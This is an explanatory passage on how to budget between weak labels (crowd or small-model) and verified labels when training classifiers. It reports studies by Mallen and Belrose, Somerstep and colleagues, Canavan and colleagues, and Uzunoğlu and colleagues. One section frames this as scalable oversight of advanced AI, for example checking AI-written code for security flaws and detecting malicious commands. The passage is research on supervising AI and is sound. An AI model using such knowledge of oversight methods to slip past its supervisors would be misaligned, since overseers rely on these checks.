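Training a classifier usually takes more verified labels to match the crowd labels than estimating a single rate does, because there is more to learn. For a linear model with $D$ features, the error from having only $n$ verified labels is roughly $vD/n$. If training on crowd labels instead adds a fixed squared error of 0.0025, as in the website's example, the two break even at $100D$ verified labels, or 10,000 for a model with 100 features. Li and Cai prove that, for simple linear learners, combining crowd and verified labels can beat every method that uses only the verified ones if there are few verified labels compared with the complexity of what the model must learn, and the best mixture of annotators captures most of that.

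Pre-training reduces how much a classifier still has to learn, so experiments are needed to find the break-even point for a language model. Mallen and Belrose measured it in 2024 on yes-or-no questions about common sense, science and short texts. The weak labels came from Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a very small language model, and the classifier was Llama-3 8B. They priced correct labels at $1 each and weak labels at 50, 10 or 1 cents. The classifier trained first on weak labels, then on correct labels for other items. Items used to decide when to stop training also counted towards the budget.

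The table shows the best average accuracy on three tasks for each budget. The figure in brackets is the share of weak labels in the best mixture.

| Budget | Weak label costs 50 cents | Weak label costs 10 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 50% (none) | 60% (all) |
| $65 | 56% (90%) | 70% (all) |
| $257 | 63% (90%) | 77% (90%) |
| $1,025 | 80% (none) | 82% (30%) |
| $4,097 | 87% (none) | 87% (none) |

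When weak labels cost 10 cents each, a small budget is best spent entirely on them, because it buys too few correct labels to train the classifier. With a budget of $257, the project can buy so many weak labels that more would add little, and the best mixture spends about half the money on correct labels. With $1,025, weak labels make up 30% of the best mixture but only about 4% of the spending. With the largest budget, the project can afford enough correct labels to do without weak ones.

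The price mattered most in the middle of this range. With $257 to spend, raising the price from 10 to 50 cents lowered the best accuracy from 77% to 63%. Reaching 70% accuracy took $17 at a price of 1 cent and $65 at 10 cents.

Mallen and Belrose also replaced the weak labeller with a larger model, Qwen-1.5 4B. Weak labels then worked better on their own, so there was less to gain from a mixture. Putting two labelled examples in the prompt during training raised accuracy by up to 5 points at the same budget, and it hardly mattered whether those examples had correct labels.

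These prices leave out the large cost of the 8,000 correct labels that the researchers used to train the weak labeller for each task. A project with a budget of $257 could not have bought them, so the results apply to projects that already have a cheap source of labels. That source's mistakes probably also differ from those caused by a shared habit, such as relying on the swear-word cue. If they followed such a cue, more weak labels would lose their value sooner.

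The best mixture also depends on the task, so a team has to find it while spending the budget. *Full or Weak annotations?* (2023) does this for image segmentation (marking which pixels belong to an object). Its method spends part of the budget, trains models on different mixtures of the labels bought so far, and uses the results to decide what to buy next. The final accuracy was close to that of the fixed mixture that turned out best.

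A few human-written examples can be very valuable even when most of the training data is computer-generated. In *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) replaced human-written training examples with computer-generated ones on eight datasets for fact-checking and question answering. Replacing up to 90% of the examples lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% lowered it severely. Adding as few as 125 human-written examples reliably improved models trained only on generated data.

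### Questions that few people can judge

Mallen and Belrose chose this problem because it is important for scalable oversight, the general problem of supervising advanced AI systems. Suppose an AI system writes complex software and its developers want to know whether the code has security flaws. Experts who can recognise subtle flaws are scarce, and each check may take them hours. Less skilled people or weaker models can label far more code, but they make more mistakes. The system may already have learned to distinguish safe code from unsafe code, in which case a few correct labels might be enough to get it to report which code is unsafe.

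The experiments only imitate this situation, since people can easily check the answers to all of the questions. For difficult questions, a project may not be able to get correct labels however much it spends. It could then verify only easier questions and hope that what the model learns from them carries over to the difficult ones.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared methods that used only verified labels on easy items, only unlabelled hard items, or both. The verified labels covered only simple statements about which of two numbers is larger. The harder tasks included judging solutions to maths problems and the truth of political statements. The models were versions of Llama 3.1 from 2024.

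Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy on the maths problems when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of the solutions. When asked whether political statements were true, nearly all methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Political leaning acts like the swear-word cue, and verified labels about the size of numbers contain no evidence against it. Combining easy labels with unlabelled hard items sometimes helped, but not reliably.

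Easy labels worked well in one case, when at least 99% of the training examples of computer commands were safe. With the larger Llama model, a detector trained on the easy labels ranked malicious commands above safe ones 87% of the time, while no method trained on the commands exceeded 75%. With the smaller model, the detector trained on easy labels reached only 67%.

### Why mixing two biased sources may not help

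If the verified items are easier than the items of interest, both the verified and crowd estimates are biased. Suppose the true share of abusive comments is still 50%, but the website's experts check only short, clear comments, of which 42% are abusive, and the crowd's estimate for all comments is 55%. Averaging the two gives the right answer only if the verified comments get a weight of 5/13, and that weight cannot be estimated from the data. If the share among the easy comments were 58% instead, every weighted average of the two would be too high. Buying more labels of either kind would reduce the random error but not the bias.

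Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. In their model, only one source of data has correct labels, and the data of interest have only weak labels. Both sources mix the same hidden types of item or behaviour, but in different proportions. The researchers prove that training on both sources together leaves an error that depends on their biases and generally does not disappear with more data.

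They also study refinement, in which a strong model sees examples with weak labels, infers what type of answer the examples call for, and writes new labels. This reduces the bias when the weak labels clearly point to the right type. But as long as the strong model gives some probability to a wrong type, the new labels stay biased, and training on more of them does not help.

Weighting the verified labels by comment type can give the right answer in this model. Suppose comments are either plain or sarcastic, and 30% of the plain ones and 70% of the sarcastic ones are abusive. If 90% of the verified comments are plain, 34% of the verified set is abusive. If one can infer from the crowd labels that half of the website's comments are plain and half are sarcastic, weighting the two rates equally gives the correct figure of 50%. This requires recognising the two types in both datasets and matching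 them correctly. It also assumes that sarcastic comments are abusive as often in the verified set as elsewhere, which fails if experts verified only the clearest examples of each type.

Somerstep and colleagues call their procedure idealised and tried it only on a small task, teaching GPT-4o-mini a particular style of answering. Training on weak labels made its answers less accurate. Refinement kept them accurate but only partly transferred the style. Grouping GPT-4o-mini's own answers and training it on the group closest to the weak labels avoided both problems.

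Easier verified items can be more useful for choosing which weak labels to trust than for teaching a model the answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) use a dataset with verified answers to train a small network that predicts whether a weak model's answer is correct from that model's internal activity. They then apply the network to a different dataset and train a stronger model only on the weak labels it rates most reliable.

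On multiple-choice questions, the selected labels raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model from 73.8% to 80.9%. Randomly chosen weak labels raised it to 74.7%, and correct labels to 81.2%. In mathematics, the network learned from an easier set of problems, and the selected labels gave 89% to 92% of the improvement that correct labels gave. But randomly chosen weak labels already gave 72% to 85%, so the selection added less than one point of accuracy in three of the four comparisons.

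This is consistent with the analysis by Somerstep and colleagues, because signs that a model is wrong may carry over between datasets even if the answers do not. The predictions became less reliable when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

A project can check whether the selection works by verifying some of the selected items from its own dataset. Uzunoğlu and colleagues use such a sample to choose how strict the selection should be. In one test, this kept 16% of the weak labels, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. For a fixed level of strictness, if 2% of the weak labels checked are wrong, a project needs about 235 verified items, by their formula, to establish with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 10%.
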